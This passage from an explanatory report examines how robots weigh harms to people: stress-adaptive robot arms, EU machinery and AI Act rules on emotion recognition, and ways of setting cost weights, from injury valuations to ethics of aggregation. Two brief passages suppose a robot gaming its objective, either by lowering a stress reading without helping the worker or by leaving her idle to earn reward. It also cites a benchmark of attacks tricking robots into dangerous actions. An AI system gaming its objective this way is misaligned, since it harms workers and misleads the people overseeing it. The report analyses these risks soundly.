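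Lagomarsino and colleagues then calculated how long two older methods would have taken. One slows the arm in proportion to how near the person is, and would have taken 283.5 seconds. The other, which Kirschner and others published in 2022, caps the arm's speed so that the chance of a sudden involuntary movement by the person stays at 15% or less. It would have taken 236.7 seconds, only 7% longer than the new method. The cap sets a risk threshold for startling someone, and it doesn't require reading the worker's emotions because its probabilities come from earlier experiments. The older methods ran in simulation on recorded movements, so the workers could not react to them, which weakens the comparison.

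In the main trial, each participant sorted ten boxes of recycling with each of three robots, in random order. Two robots followed a fixed path, one always with the fastest timing and the other always with the smoothest. The third adapted its path and pace.

| | Fastest | Smoothest | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boxes per minute | 2.17 | 0.47 | 1.64 |
| Worker's errors per box | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
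| Heart-rhythm ratio (higher suggests more mental effort) | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The adaptive robot produced 24% fewer boxes than the fastest one, but the workers made far fewer mistakes with it. If each mistake spoiled one box, the two robots would have produced almost the same number of good boxes, about 1.6 a minute. Workers also reported less effort and time pressure with the adaptive robot than with the fastest, and rated it above the other two robots for comfort and perceived safety. Eight of them said the robots with a fixed path came too close.

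These results show that an arm that moves at a moderate pace and keeps its distance is better than either extreme, but not that reading the worker's stress helped. The trial had no robot that ran at a steady medium pace, say at the eighth timing, and such a robot might have done as well without a chest strap. The adaptive robot also differed from the other two in both path and pace, so it's unclear whether its path or its pace made people more comfortable.

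The heart data are also hard to interpret. Workers handled more than four times as many boxes per minute with the fastest robot as with the smoothest, and physical work raises heart rate whether or not the work is stressful. Borghi, Ruo and colleagues found that measures based on the raw time between heartbeats were about 42% accurate at evaluating stress, compared with 67% to 69% for two measures of how much that time varies.

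### A cost that rises with aggression

*Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (Yusuf, Nasir and Khan, 2026) includes the worker's emotions in the robot's cost function. The robot cannot observe emotions, so it assigns them probabilities and updates these as the worker moves. It tracks motivation and aggression, each of which can be low, medium or high. Aggression here mainly means working forcefully, in a way that could bring the worker's arm into the robot's path.

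In the case study, the robot infers the worker's aggression and motivation only from how fast she moves. If she moves fast, it puts the chance of high aggression and the chance of high motivation at 85% each, so it cannot distinguish an aggressive worker from a motivated one.

The robot divides distance into four levels, which Yusuf and colleagues base on three circles around the worker. The smallest circle covers her working area, the next covers the reach of her outstretched arms, and the largest covers the floor she would hit if she fell over. The distance d is 1, 2 or 3 for these circles and 0 for a collision. The cost is then:

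> cost = k₁ × task cost + k₂ × safety cost

The task cost has seven terms. It charges for distance between robot and worker during a joint task, for tasks that nobody has taken on, for low motivation, for a joint task that the two haven't both accepted, for neglecting an urgent task, and for the work that the robot and the worker each have left. The safety cost, with a for aggression and m for motivation (both from 0 to 2), is:

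> safety cost = β₁(3 − d) + β₂e^(β₃(a − 3)d) + β₄e^(−β₅(m + 1)d) + β₆ae^(−d)

The first term charges for closeness whatever the worker's mood. The other three make closeness more expensive when she is aggressive or unmotivated, but the robot drops all three during a joint task. The table shows the result with every coefficient set to 1 and motivation low. The last column is for a joint task on which both have two steps of work left, and it adds the part of the task cost that depends on distance:

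| Distance | Separate tasks, low aggression | Separate tasks, high aggression | Joint task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (collision) | 5.00 | 7.00 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.42 | 3.47 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.54 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 12 |

For separate tasks, the formula works as its designers intended. Retreating from the second circle to the third lowers the cost by 1.34 if the worker is aggressive and by 1.09 if she isn't.

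In the joint task, aggression makes no difference, even though the robot and worker are closest then. A collision also carries the lowest total penalty, because the penalty for distance outweighs the penalty for danger. The robot cannot choose to hit the worker, since its command for moving closer stops at the smallest circle. But the cost function doesn't reward it for backing away from a worker who is about to bump into it. To fix this, the designer would have to make the safety weight k₂ more than four times the task weight k₁, or treat a collision as a separate event with its own penalty.

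Yusuf and colleagues tested the framework only in simulation, over 20 steps with three tasks and no human participants. They chose the values roughly, for demonstration, and advise against using them in real work without further validation.

### Lowering the reading without helping the worker

A robot that acts on an estimate of distress can lower the estimate without improving the worker's experience. In the trial with the recycling boxes, the smoothest robot produced the lowest stress readings, so a robot that minimised only those readings would choose the same timing. But workers found the smoothest robot more frustrating than the adaptive one, more than half called it unnecessarily slow, and its output was 78% lower than the fastest robot's. Lagomarsino and colleagues avoid this outcome by keeping speed in the objective and by asking workers how they felt as well as measuring their heart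 activity.

The other side effects are predictions, and neither system has shown them in a trial. One is that anxious people may get worse service. Lagomarsino and colleagues did observe the first step towards this. In one participant's recording, the arm took longer over each box when the participant's stress rose, as it should. Over a whole shift, an anxious worker would therefore finish fewer boxes than a calm colleague with the same skill. A manager who compared their output would attribute the robot's slower pace to the worker. A factory could prevent this by excluding output from adaptive stations when it assesses staff.

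A mobile robot could even avoid anxious people altogether. Suppose each visit to deliver parts has a 20% chance of distressing Carla and a 5% chance of distressing David. With the weights from the boiling-water example, the expected penalty is 0.2 for a visit to Carla and 0.05 for a visit to David. The robot will skip Carla whenever the delivery would save her less than 20 seconds, but David only when it would save him less than five. Carla ends up fetching more of her own parts because she is nervous. To prevent this, the designer can guarantee everyone the same deliveries as a hard constraint and let the estimate of distress change only how the robot approaches.

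People who show little distress have the opposite problem. The adaptive arm would speed up for a quiet worker, much as the robot in the previous section always passes the quiet resident. It ignores small falls in the time between heartbeats but speeds up after every small rise. If a worker's heart barely reacts to stress, perhaps because of medication, her readings will drift slightly above and below the resting value. If half of the 30-second readings are small rises, the arm moves from the eighth timing to the fifteenth in about seven minutes, even if she is struggling to keep up.

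The camera data could also be misleading when a worker is frightened. The software counts how often she glances at the robot, not how long she looks. If she is too scared to take her eyes off the arm, her attention score rises to 1, but her glances add almost nothing to the estimate of her mental effort. The arm may then come as close as 0.25 metres before it stops.

To guard against such mistakes, Lagomarsino and colleagues record each person's resting heartbeat before work starts and combine the heart data with data from the camera. The baseline helps with people whose hearts are naturally fast or slow, but it fails with someone who is already anxious when she puts on the strap, because the software will treat her anxious heartbeat as her resting one.

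A robot that learned by trial and error could also discover tricks that lower the stress signal. If it were rewarded for a slow heartbeat, it could earn the reward by leaving the worker with nothing to do. Neither of these systems learns this way. The adaptive arm follows a fixed rule and can choose only from 15 timings and a range of distances, which leaves little room for tricks. Yusuf and colleagues' robot calculates its behaviour in advance from a model, but it has a related weakness. It is penalised for low motivation, which it infers from the worker's speed, so a worker who hurried to satisfy the robot would look like an improvement, at least until the estimate of her aggression also rose.

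A worker who notices that touching her face slows the arm may do it whenever she wants a rest. That might be fine, but a dial would let her slow the arm openly. Lagomarsino and colleagues cite earlier research finding that operators prefer to decide the timing of a task themselves. A dial also needs no estimate of distress, although a worker under pressure from her manager may not dare to turn it down.

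### Two European laws on stress at work

A company that wanted to use such a robot in the European Union would face one law that requires designers to reduce stress and another that restricts how employers may measure it. The first is the machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Its ergonomics section, reproduced on the website Certifico, requires designers to eliminate the operator's discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress, or reduce them "to the minimum possible". They must take account of principles such as giving people enough space to move and "avoiding a machine-determined work rate".

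The adaptive arm doesn't clearly satisfy that last principle. It adjusts its pace to the worker, which is better than a conveyor belt that never slows down, but the software still sets the pace. A dial that she controlled would satisfy the principle more clearly.

The technical standards that will give designers the details are still being prepared. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Signed, sealed, delivered*, the formal request for these standards covers psychological stress and cognitive workload, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) particularly welcomed.

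*Ergonomics, Human Factors and Machinery*, from FEES, a European federation of ergonomics societies, gives 20 January 2027 as the date the regulation is due to take effect, with some articles applying earlier. FEES appears to have written this before the latest change to the law, so a manufacturer should confirm the date in the EU's current consolidated text, dated 29 May 2026.

The second law is the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

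The non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the exception narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, and general monitoring of stress levels does not qualify, even if the employer aims to prevent burnout. An employer may measure anxiety or boredom only where high stress or poor concentration would create a specific danger, such as around dangerous machines or chemicals. Even then, the employer must first look for a less intrusive method and may not use the data for anything else. The Commission adds that continuous monitoring with wearable devices may itself increase stress.

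The Commission's guidelines allow a system to track where exam candidates look if it doesn't infer their emotions, so measuring whether a worker faces the robot is probably allowed. But heart recordings and body movements count as biometric data, and using them to estimate stress at work requires the safety exception. A factory could try to justify slowing the arm for a stressed worker who might otherwise make a dangerous mistake, but it would struggle to justify speeding the arm up when she relaxes, because the purpose is to raise output.

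The safety argument for monitoring a worker's stress also weakens as the robot gets safer. If fixed limits on force and speed already prevent injury, a stressed worker is in no particular danger from the robot, and the employer has no safety reason to monitor her. If the robot lacks such limits, adding them is less intrusive than monitoring her.

Yusuf and colleagues' robot would have more trouble complying with the guidelines. They prohibit assessing employees' motivation, so that variable would have to be removed. Estimating aggression from body movements might fall under the safety exception, but the robot could get most of the benefit by tracking how fast an arm is approaching, without inferring the worker's mood.

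The two laws conflict only if a designer tries to reduce stress by monitoring it during the job. The machinery regulation's ergonomics requirement concerns the design of the machine, so a manufacturer can ask volunteers how they feel about various speeds and distances, choose settings that most of them find comfortable, and sell the robot without stress sensors. Kulić's experiment supports this approach, since the arm's speed predicted people's anxiety better than their body signals did. The speed cap based on involuntary movements also supports it, since the cap added only 7% to the time. But fixed settings suit the average volunteer, so a more nervous worker has to ask for a slower robot.

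The rules are looser for care robots, which the Commission places outside the ban. A care home could therefore use one that estimates residents' distress, although the law would treat the system as high-risk and impose further duties. The home is also a workplace, and a camera that watches residents will film the nurses too. The guidelines allow for a system that sometimes infers a nurse's emotions by accident, but the home must take precautions against screening its staff and make sure that they aren't harmed as a result.

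## Where the weights come from

Designers chose most of the weights so far using their own judgement. Kasenberg and Scheutz chose 40,000 for an injury, the Munich planner started with equal weights, and the weights in the boiling-water table are invented. A designer who wants firmer numbers can use the monetary values that governments assign to injuries, infer weights from people's choices, grade hazards by a safety standard, or have a language model score pictures of the scene.

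### Injuries as fractions of a life

A government deciding whether to pay for a crash barrier has to compare deaths with injuries, delays and money. US agencies do this with the value of a statistical life (VSL), the sum they use for preventing one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million, in 2025 terms. The figure is based on what people would pay for small reductions in risk, and is not the price of anybody's life. The US Department of Health and Human Services (2021) gives the example of 10,000 people who would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying that year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

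The evidence comes mainly from wages. Employers have to pay more for dangerous jobs, and economists estimate how much more after allowing for other differences between the jobs. The department found 15 wage studies that used a complete census of US workplace deaths and averaged nine of them, according to its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016*. The nine estimates ranged from about $7 million to $13 million per life in 2012 dollars. The department left out two others, at about $22 million and $36 million, as implausibly high.

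Wage studies can't put a price on every severity of injury, so the department gets those values another way. Researchers rated injuries in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year, and calculated the share of a person's remaining healthy life that each MAIS level takes away. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, still uses the resulting fractions. Multiplying them by $14.2 million gives a price for each level:

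| Worst injury (MAIS) | Fraction of VSL | Value | Number equal to one death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, minor | 0.003 | $43,000 | 333 |
| 2, moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 | 21 |
| 3, serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million | 9.5 |
| 4, severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million | 3.8 |
| 5, critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million | 1.7 |

The injury scale only ranks injuries, so these fractions supply the relative weights that a cost function needs. They differ a lot from the boiling-water weights, in which a death counts 100 times as much as a serious injury.

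The department applies the same VSL to everyone, whatever their age or income, so a robot using it would have no reason to steer towards the older of two people. But the injury fractions are averages, and an 85-year-old probably loses more of her remaining independence to a broken hip than the average crash victim does. The fractions also leave out medical bills and lost work, which FMCSA adds separately.

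The scale doesn't measure distress or closeness. If a robot terrifies someone without touching them, their MAIS is 0, and the fraction for MAIS 0 is zero. The department does price some comfort, and in its June 2026 slides, *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis*, it tells applicants for road and rail grants that they can claim a benefit for more comfortable journeys, such as those from better stations and footpaths. Economists could price a calmer robot in a similar way, by asking people what they would pay for one. But according to the 2016 guidance, answers to hypothetical questions may not match what people would do, and the sums people name often don't rise in proportion to the risk.

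### Weights inferred from choices

Wage studies infer people's values from their choices, and inverse reinforcement learning does the same from their movements. The designer lists the features that might matter, such as travel time, acceleration and clearance from other people, and records how people walk. The software starts with an initial set of weights, generates the paths those weights would produce, and compares the paths' average features with those of the recordings. If the real pedestrians kept more distance than the simulated ones, the software raises the weight on closeness and repeats the process.

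Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned weights from recordings of pedestrians. Their model also covered the choice between passing someone on the left and on the right. It matched pedestrians' behaviour better than earlier methods did, and a real robot used it to get around an office with people in it. The robot could also learn from someone driving it by remote control, so designers didn't have to assume that people want the same distance from robots as from each other.

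Preference queries need no recordings. The software shows somebody two possible movements and asks which is better. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues did this with a simulated car. Their software chose each pair of drives so that the answer would rule out as many of the remaining candidate weights as possible. It found the right weights faster than software that didn't choose its questions this way. Methods of this kind usually assume that people make mistakes, and make more of them when the options are close:

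> chance of choosing B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(cost of B − cost of A))

Both methods work well for closeness, which comes up on every trip, and badly for death. Suppose a resident's true weights are those in the boiling-water table. Plans A and B score 0.702 and 0.441 (lower is better), so by the formula she picks the detour 56% of the time. If distress mattered twice as much to her, she would pick it 60% of the time, and detecting the difference would take about 700 answers (at two standard errors, if the software already knew her other weights). Doubling the weight on serious injury changes the 56% by only 1.5 percentage points, which would take about 4,500 answers to detect, and detecting a doubled weight on death would take about 16 million.

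The designer could ask about bigger risks, such as a one-in-ten chance of death, and get clearer answers. But they would be about a situation nobody has been in, and the Department of Transportation distrusts such hypothetical answers.

Recordings have the same gap. Ten thousand trips at plan B's level of risk would contain 0.04 serious injuries on average, so almost certainly none. The software can still learn from people's caution, since they carry hot pans differently from cold ones. But caution depends on both how bad a person thinks a burn would be and how likely she thinks it is. Someone who keeps well away from the armchair may dislike burns no more than most people do but overestimate how often pans spill, and the software can't tell that from her path alone. Wage studies have this problem too, because workers may misjudge the dangers of their jobs. Economists can at least compare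 wages with a national census of workplace deaths, but nothing similar exists for home robots.

People also tend to judge harm by what could happen to them. In *Personal Safety is More Important Than Cost of Damage During Robot Failure* (Adubor, St. John and Steinfeld, 2017), participants rated falling drinking glasses as a worse robot failure than a falling laptop, apparently because they were close to the breaking glass. The study's hypothesis had been that people would rate failures by the cost of the damage. A robot that learned from its owner's answers might therefore protect visitors less well than it protects the owner.

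### Grades and severities that designers set

Designers can also start from a safety standard. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of nine scenarios that test whether an attacker could trick a robot into dangerous behaviour. It takes three kinds of limit from ISO/TS 15066: a minimum distance between a dangerous tool and a person, a maximum speed for the gripper and for moving objects, and a list of things the robot must not touch. It sorts violations into critical, dangerous and risky, in descending order of potential harm. A violation is critical if the robot comes too close to people's space with something like a knife or a welding torch. Failing at the task alone doesn't count as a violation.

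The grade depends on which limit the robot breaks, so a knife one centimetre inside the buffer and a knife in somebody's arm are both critical. The grades are also only ranks, like the levels of the injury scale. Ranks are enough for a benchmark because Huang and colleagues can report each grade separately. Their attacks succeeded 52% of the time in critical scenarios, 67% in dangerous ones and 50% in risky ones. A planner has to choose a single plan, so it needs either a strict ranking of the grades or a number for each.

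Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, do use numbers. They assume that any robot will sooner or later drop something or collapse, and they want it to move so that the failure does little damage. Their planner minimises this sum over the time steps of a movement:

> cost = motion cost + w × (chance of a harmful interaction × severity)

The second part covers every pairing of a hazard (the robot's body, the object it carries and that object's contents) with a person or thing nearby, so hot coffee above a child can have a different severity from iced water above a carpet.

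For their test, Nguyen and colleagues simulated a robot arm that carried an object across a table. They gave fragile objects a severity of 10 and ordinary ones a severity of 2, and set w to 1. They estimated the chance of an interaction from how far the carried object overlapped each object below it, seen from above. Then they ran each of four paths 60 times, with a 25% chance per run that the arm would drop its load:

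| Path | Motion cost | Predicted safety cost | Total | Safety cost in simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

Path 2 has the lowest total, by 0.012, but it did 14 times as much damage in simulation as path 3. If w were above about 1.18, the planner would choose path 3, and above about 4.7 it would choose path 4. The motion cost measures how far the joints turn, so w is an exchange rate between turning a joint and breaking a glass, and few people have any intuition about that. (Each path had only about 15 drops, so a few unlucky ones may explain part of the gap between prediction and simulation.)

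The formula also leaves out how often the robot fails. A robot that drops something once in 10,000 trips would choose the same paths as one that drops something on every tenth trip, although the second is 1,000 times as dangerous. A designer would have to build the failure rate into w and change w whenever the gripper wore out.

### A limit in place of a weight

Constrained learning spares the designer from choosing w. She sets a limit on the average amount of harm, and the software finds a multiplier that keeps the robot within it. After each round of practice it applies this rule, without letting the multiplier fall below zero:

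> new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (measured harm − limit)

Suppose the designer of the home robot limits expected distress to 0.1 per trip and uses a step size of 0.1. Without the closeness penalty, the detour is the best plan for any weight on distress between about 0.59 and 112. The multiplier starts at zero, so the robot takes the direct route and causes distress of 0.2, which is 0.1 over the limit. The multiplier therefore rises by 0.01 a round. After about 60 rounds it passes 0.59, and the detour becomes the best plan. Distress drops to 0.05, and the multiplier slowly falls until the direct route is best again. Over time, the robot takes the direct route on a third of its trips, which makes average distress exactly 0.1.

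Distress still has a weight, about 0.59, but the software calculated it. People can discuss a limit more easily than a weight, because they can picture how many frights a week they would put up with. But the limit doesn't show how much weight it puts on distress. Any limit between 0.05 and 0.2 gives the same weight of 0.59. At 0.04, the detour is no longer calm enough, and the weight rises to about 112, where the robot is willing to wait ten minutes on a fifth of its trips. A designer who tightened the limit from 0.06 to 0.04 might not realise that she had made the weight on distress nearly 200 times as large.

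The software also has to measure the harm to determine whether to raise the multiplier. This is easy for space violations, but checking a limit of one serious injury per million trips would require many millions of trips, or a simulator that models rare accidents accurately.

### Five questions for a language model

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) criticise the multiplier because it tends to swing up and down, as in the example, and limits harm only on average. They work with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Alongside the robot's controller, they train a second network, the critic, to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. Training rewards only progress on the task when the critic's estimate is above a threshold, and only getting back to safety when it is below. A multiplier still sets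 how strongly training pushes towards safety, but it has no effect when the estimate is above the threshold.

The critic needs to know how dangerous each moment is. Labelling every camera frame by hand would take too long, so Tayal and Nambi ask a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) to score each frame from 0 to 1 on five questions. They then multiply the scores by weights and add them up:

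| Question | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 |
| Is the robot touching an obstacle? | 5 |
| Is it moving towards an obstacle? | 4 |
| How much room does it have to manoeuvre? | 3 |
| How hidden is the obstacle? | 2 |

Tayal and Nambi argue that asking a language model separate questions works better than asking it for one safety score, because they can see which question went wrong and fix it. They calibrate the weighted total of the model's scores with one yes-or-no label per practice run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. The calibration only stretches and shifts the total, so it can't correct the weights relative to one another. They chose those weights by hand, as whole numbers from 1 to 5.

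Tayal and Nambi tested the method in five simulated settings against SafeVLA, an earlier system with an ordinary multiplier. The share of runs in which the robot reached its goal without a violation rose by 13 percentage points on average, to between 32% and 68%. They also report a 57% drop in safety cost, but the average in their results table is about 47%.

The scoring is less convincing. On difficult frames from just before contact, Tayal and Nambi measured how often the calibrated score ranked an unsafe frame as more dangerous than a safe one. With the five questions, it did so 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding two questions suggested by a larger model raised this to 61%. A smaller scoring model got exactly 50% with the same five questions. The robot trained with it still succeeded in 56% of its runs, compared with 54% for the better scorer, but had a slightly higher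 safety cost.

Tayal and Nambi also replaced the scores with a yes-or-no signal for whether the robot had hit something. In two of the four settings, the robot had much lower safety costs but completed its task far less often. So the graded scores seem to help the robot complete its task more than they help it avoid harm.

None of these tests involved injury to a person. In one of them, the safety cost measured intrusion on space, as the number of time steps that a wheeled robot spent within 0.6 metres of a cylinder. A language model could presumably answer questions about people too, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest using one to estimate severities from images. Someone would still have to decide how much a person's fear counts against the risk of a burn from a hot pan, and find a way to check the model's answers.

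### What a second is worth

In the boiling-water example, the detour scores better than the direct route only because of the terms for distress and closeness. With those terms included, it would still score better if death and injury both had a weight of zero. Without them, the weight on death would have to be 90 times as large, or the weight on serious injury 2.5 times as large, for the detour to be the better plan. In an ordinary case like this one, it therefore matters most to get the weights on distress and closeness right, although these harms are the hardest to measure. The weight on death causes the most argument but hardly affects the choice.

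That conclusion depends on the price of time, though. These are the best plans for different costs per second:

| Terms in the total | Wait | Detour | Direct route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five | below 0.00016 | 0.00016 to 0.027 | above 0.027 |
| Only death, injury and time | below 0.00007 | 0.00007 to 0.0041 | above 0.0041 |

The risk of injury alone justifies the detour if the penalty per second is below 0.0041. The table's invented penalty of 0.01 falls between 0.0041 and 0.027, where the detour is justified only if distress and closeness are counted too.

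Public policy puts a second far lower. The Department of Transportation's slides value a traveller's time at $21.80 an hour, or about 0.6 cents a second, next to a VSL of $13.7 million for the same base year. A serious injury is then worth $1.44 million, or about 240 million seconds. In the boiling-water table it is worth only a million seconds. If the weight on serious injury stays at 10,000, a second should cost about 0.00004, and the robot should wait, whether or not distress and closeness count. In dollars, without those two terms, the plans come to:

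| | Death and injury | Time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct route | $14.41 | $0.12 | $14.53 |
| Detour | $5.77 | $0.21 | $5.98 |
| Wait | $0 | $3.63 | $3.63 |

An hour of a robot's time isn't worth the same as an hour of a traveller's. If nobody needs the water, waiting costs less than $3.63. If two people are waiting for it, the delay costs $7.27 and the detour, at $6.19, is better. The chances of injury, including the zero for waiting, are also invented. Still, a designer who gives a second a weight of 0.01 because both seem small has in effect priced the robot's time at about $5,200 an hour. At the same rate, each fright costs $144 and each space violation $29. Few people would pay $29 to stop a robot passing close to them once, let alone ten times a day, so the weight on closeness looks too high as well. Converting weights into money is a quick way to check them, even for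 someone who dislikes putting a price on injuries.

### Fifty thousand intrusions and one serious injury

With the boiling-water weights, 50,000 space violations add up to one serious injury. If a violation were worth $1 instead of $29, it would take about 1.4 million, but with any finite weights, some number of violations adds up to a serious injury.

This affects what a robot does when the harms fall on different people. Suppose a hospital robot can go down a busy corridor, where it will pass too close to 40 people, or around a blind corner, where it might knock over a patient. The 40 intrusions have a total weight of 40 × 0.2 = 8. The robot will take the corner unless the chance of seriously injuring the patient is above 8 in 10,000, or one in 1,250. Most people would find it outrageous to put a patient at that risk to spare 40 others a moment's awkwardness.

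The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a reason for the outrage in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines Jones, trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon holds that we must rescue him however many people are watching. He argues that a principle has to be justifiable to each person separately, and no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's. The viewers can't pool their complaints, because nobody experiences the sum of their disappointment. Likewise, each person in the hospital corridor must weigh one brief intrusion against the patient's risk of a broken hip.

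In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross defends adding up harms across people. He argues that one death is less bad than some large number of injuries that are almost as bad as death, and that each of those is less bad than a large number of slightly milder injuries. If the steps continue down to headaches and "worse than" carries over from step to step, enough headaches are worse than a death. Anyone who uses the government's fractions already accepts most of these steps, since 333 minor injuries equal one death. Anyone who objects has to say which step fails or deny that the comparisons carry over. Norcross also points out that a lower national speed limit would save lives, but most people think it acceptable to go without one for convenience.

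Scanlon's defenders can answer that drivers share both the convenience and the danger. Similarly, the 10,000 people who each pay $1,000 for safety each get a smaller risk in return. The resident in the armchair bears both the intrusion and the risk of a scald, so trading one against the other for her sake, at a rate she would accept, doesn't sacrifice her to anybody. But the objection has force in the hospital, because the patient around the corner gets nothing from the empty corridor.

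In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve argues for adding up claims only if each is "relevant" to the strongest claim on the other side. A smaller harm is relevant to a larger one if a person could permissibly spare herself the smaller harm instead of saving a stranger from the larger. Someone may save her own leg instead of a stranger's life, so enough lost legs can outweigh a death. She may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. By this test, a moment of crowding is irrelevant to a broken hip, but a serious injury is relevant to a death, and severe distress may well be relevant to a minor burn. The robot's cost function would then need a table of which grades of harm are relevant to which.

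Limited aggregation is hard to program because almost any two routes differ slightly in the chance of a serious injury. If any such difference makes closeness irrelevant, closeness almost never counts, and the robot behaves much as it does under a strict ranking. The designer could instead multiply each harm by its probability before comparing claims. A one-in-a-million chance of serious injury then has a weight of 0.01, less than a single intrusion at 0.2, so the intrusions become relevant and the robot adds them up. But if a million robots each take one such chance to spare people from crowding, about one person will be seriously injured, which is the kind of result limited aggregation was supposed to prevent.

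Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) treat the problem formally in *Quantifying Harm*. They start with one person and no uncertainty. An action harms her if it causes her to end up both below a default level of wellbeing and below where she would have been under an alternative action. The amount is:

> harm = the lower of (default level, level under the alternative) − actual level

Suppose the default is 100. If a robot scalds a man and leaves him at 40 when he would otherwise have been at 100, the harm is 60. If he would have been at 70 anyway, the harm is 30. A robot that helps a man out of bed and leaves him at 100, when he would have been at 60 without it, does no harm, however close it comes to him. This fits the way people think about nurses better than a fixed penalty for closeness does. But somebody has to choose the default. A robot that brings no coffee hasn't harmed a resident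 who couldn't count on getting it, but a robot that delivers her medicine late may well have harmed her if she depends on it for that.

Beckers and colleagues then extend the measure to uncertain outcomes and to groups. They show that adding up each person's expected harm, as most cost functions in robotics do, can give counterintuitive answers, and they discuss alternatives from decision theory.

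A simple alternative is to give large harms more than proportional weight before adding them. If the designer raises each harm to the power of 1.5, one serious injury equals 11 million space violations instead of 50,000, though a large enough fleet would still reach that number in time. The order of the steps also matters. If the designer calculates expected harms first and then applies the power, the patient's small risk shrinks along with the intrusions, and the hospital robot would take the corner at a risk of up to about one in 4,300. If she applies the power to the injury itself and then multiplies by its probability, the robot takes the corner only if the risk is below about one in 280,000.
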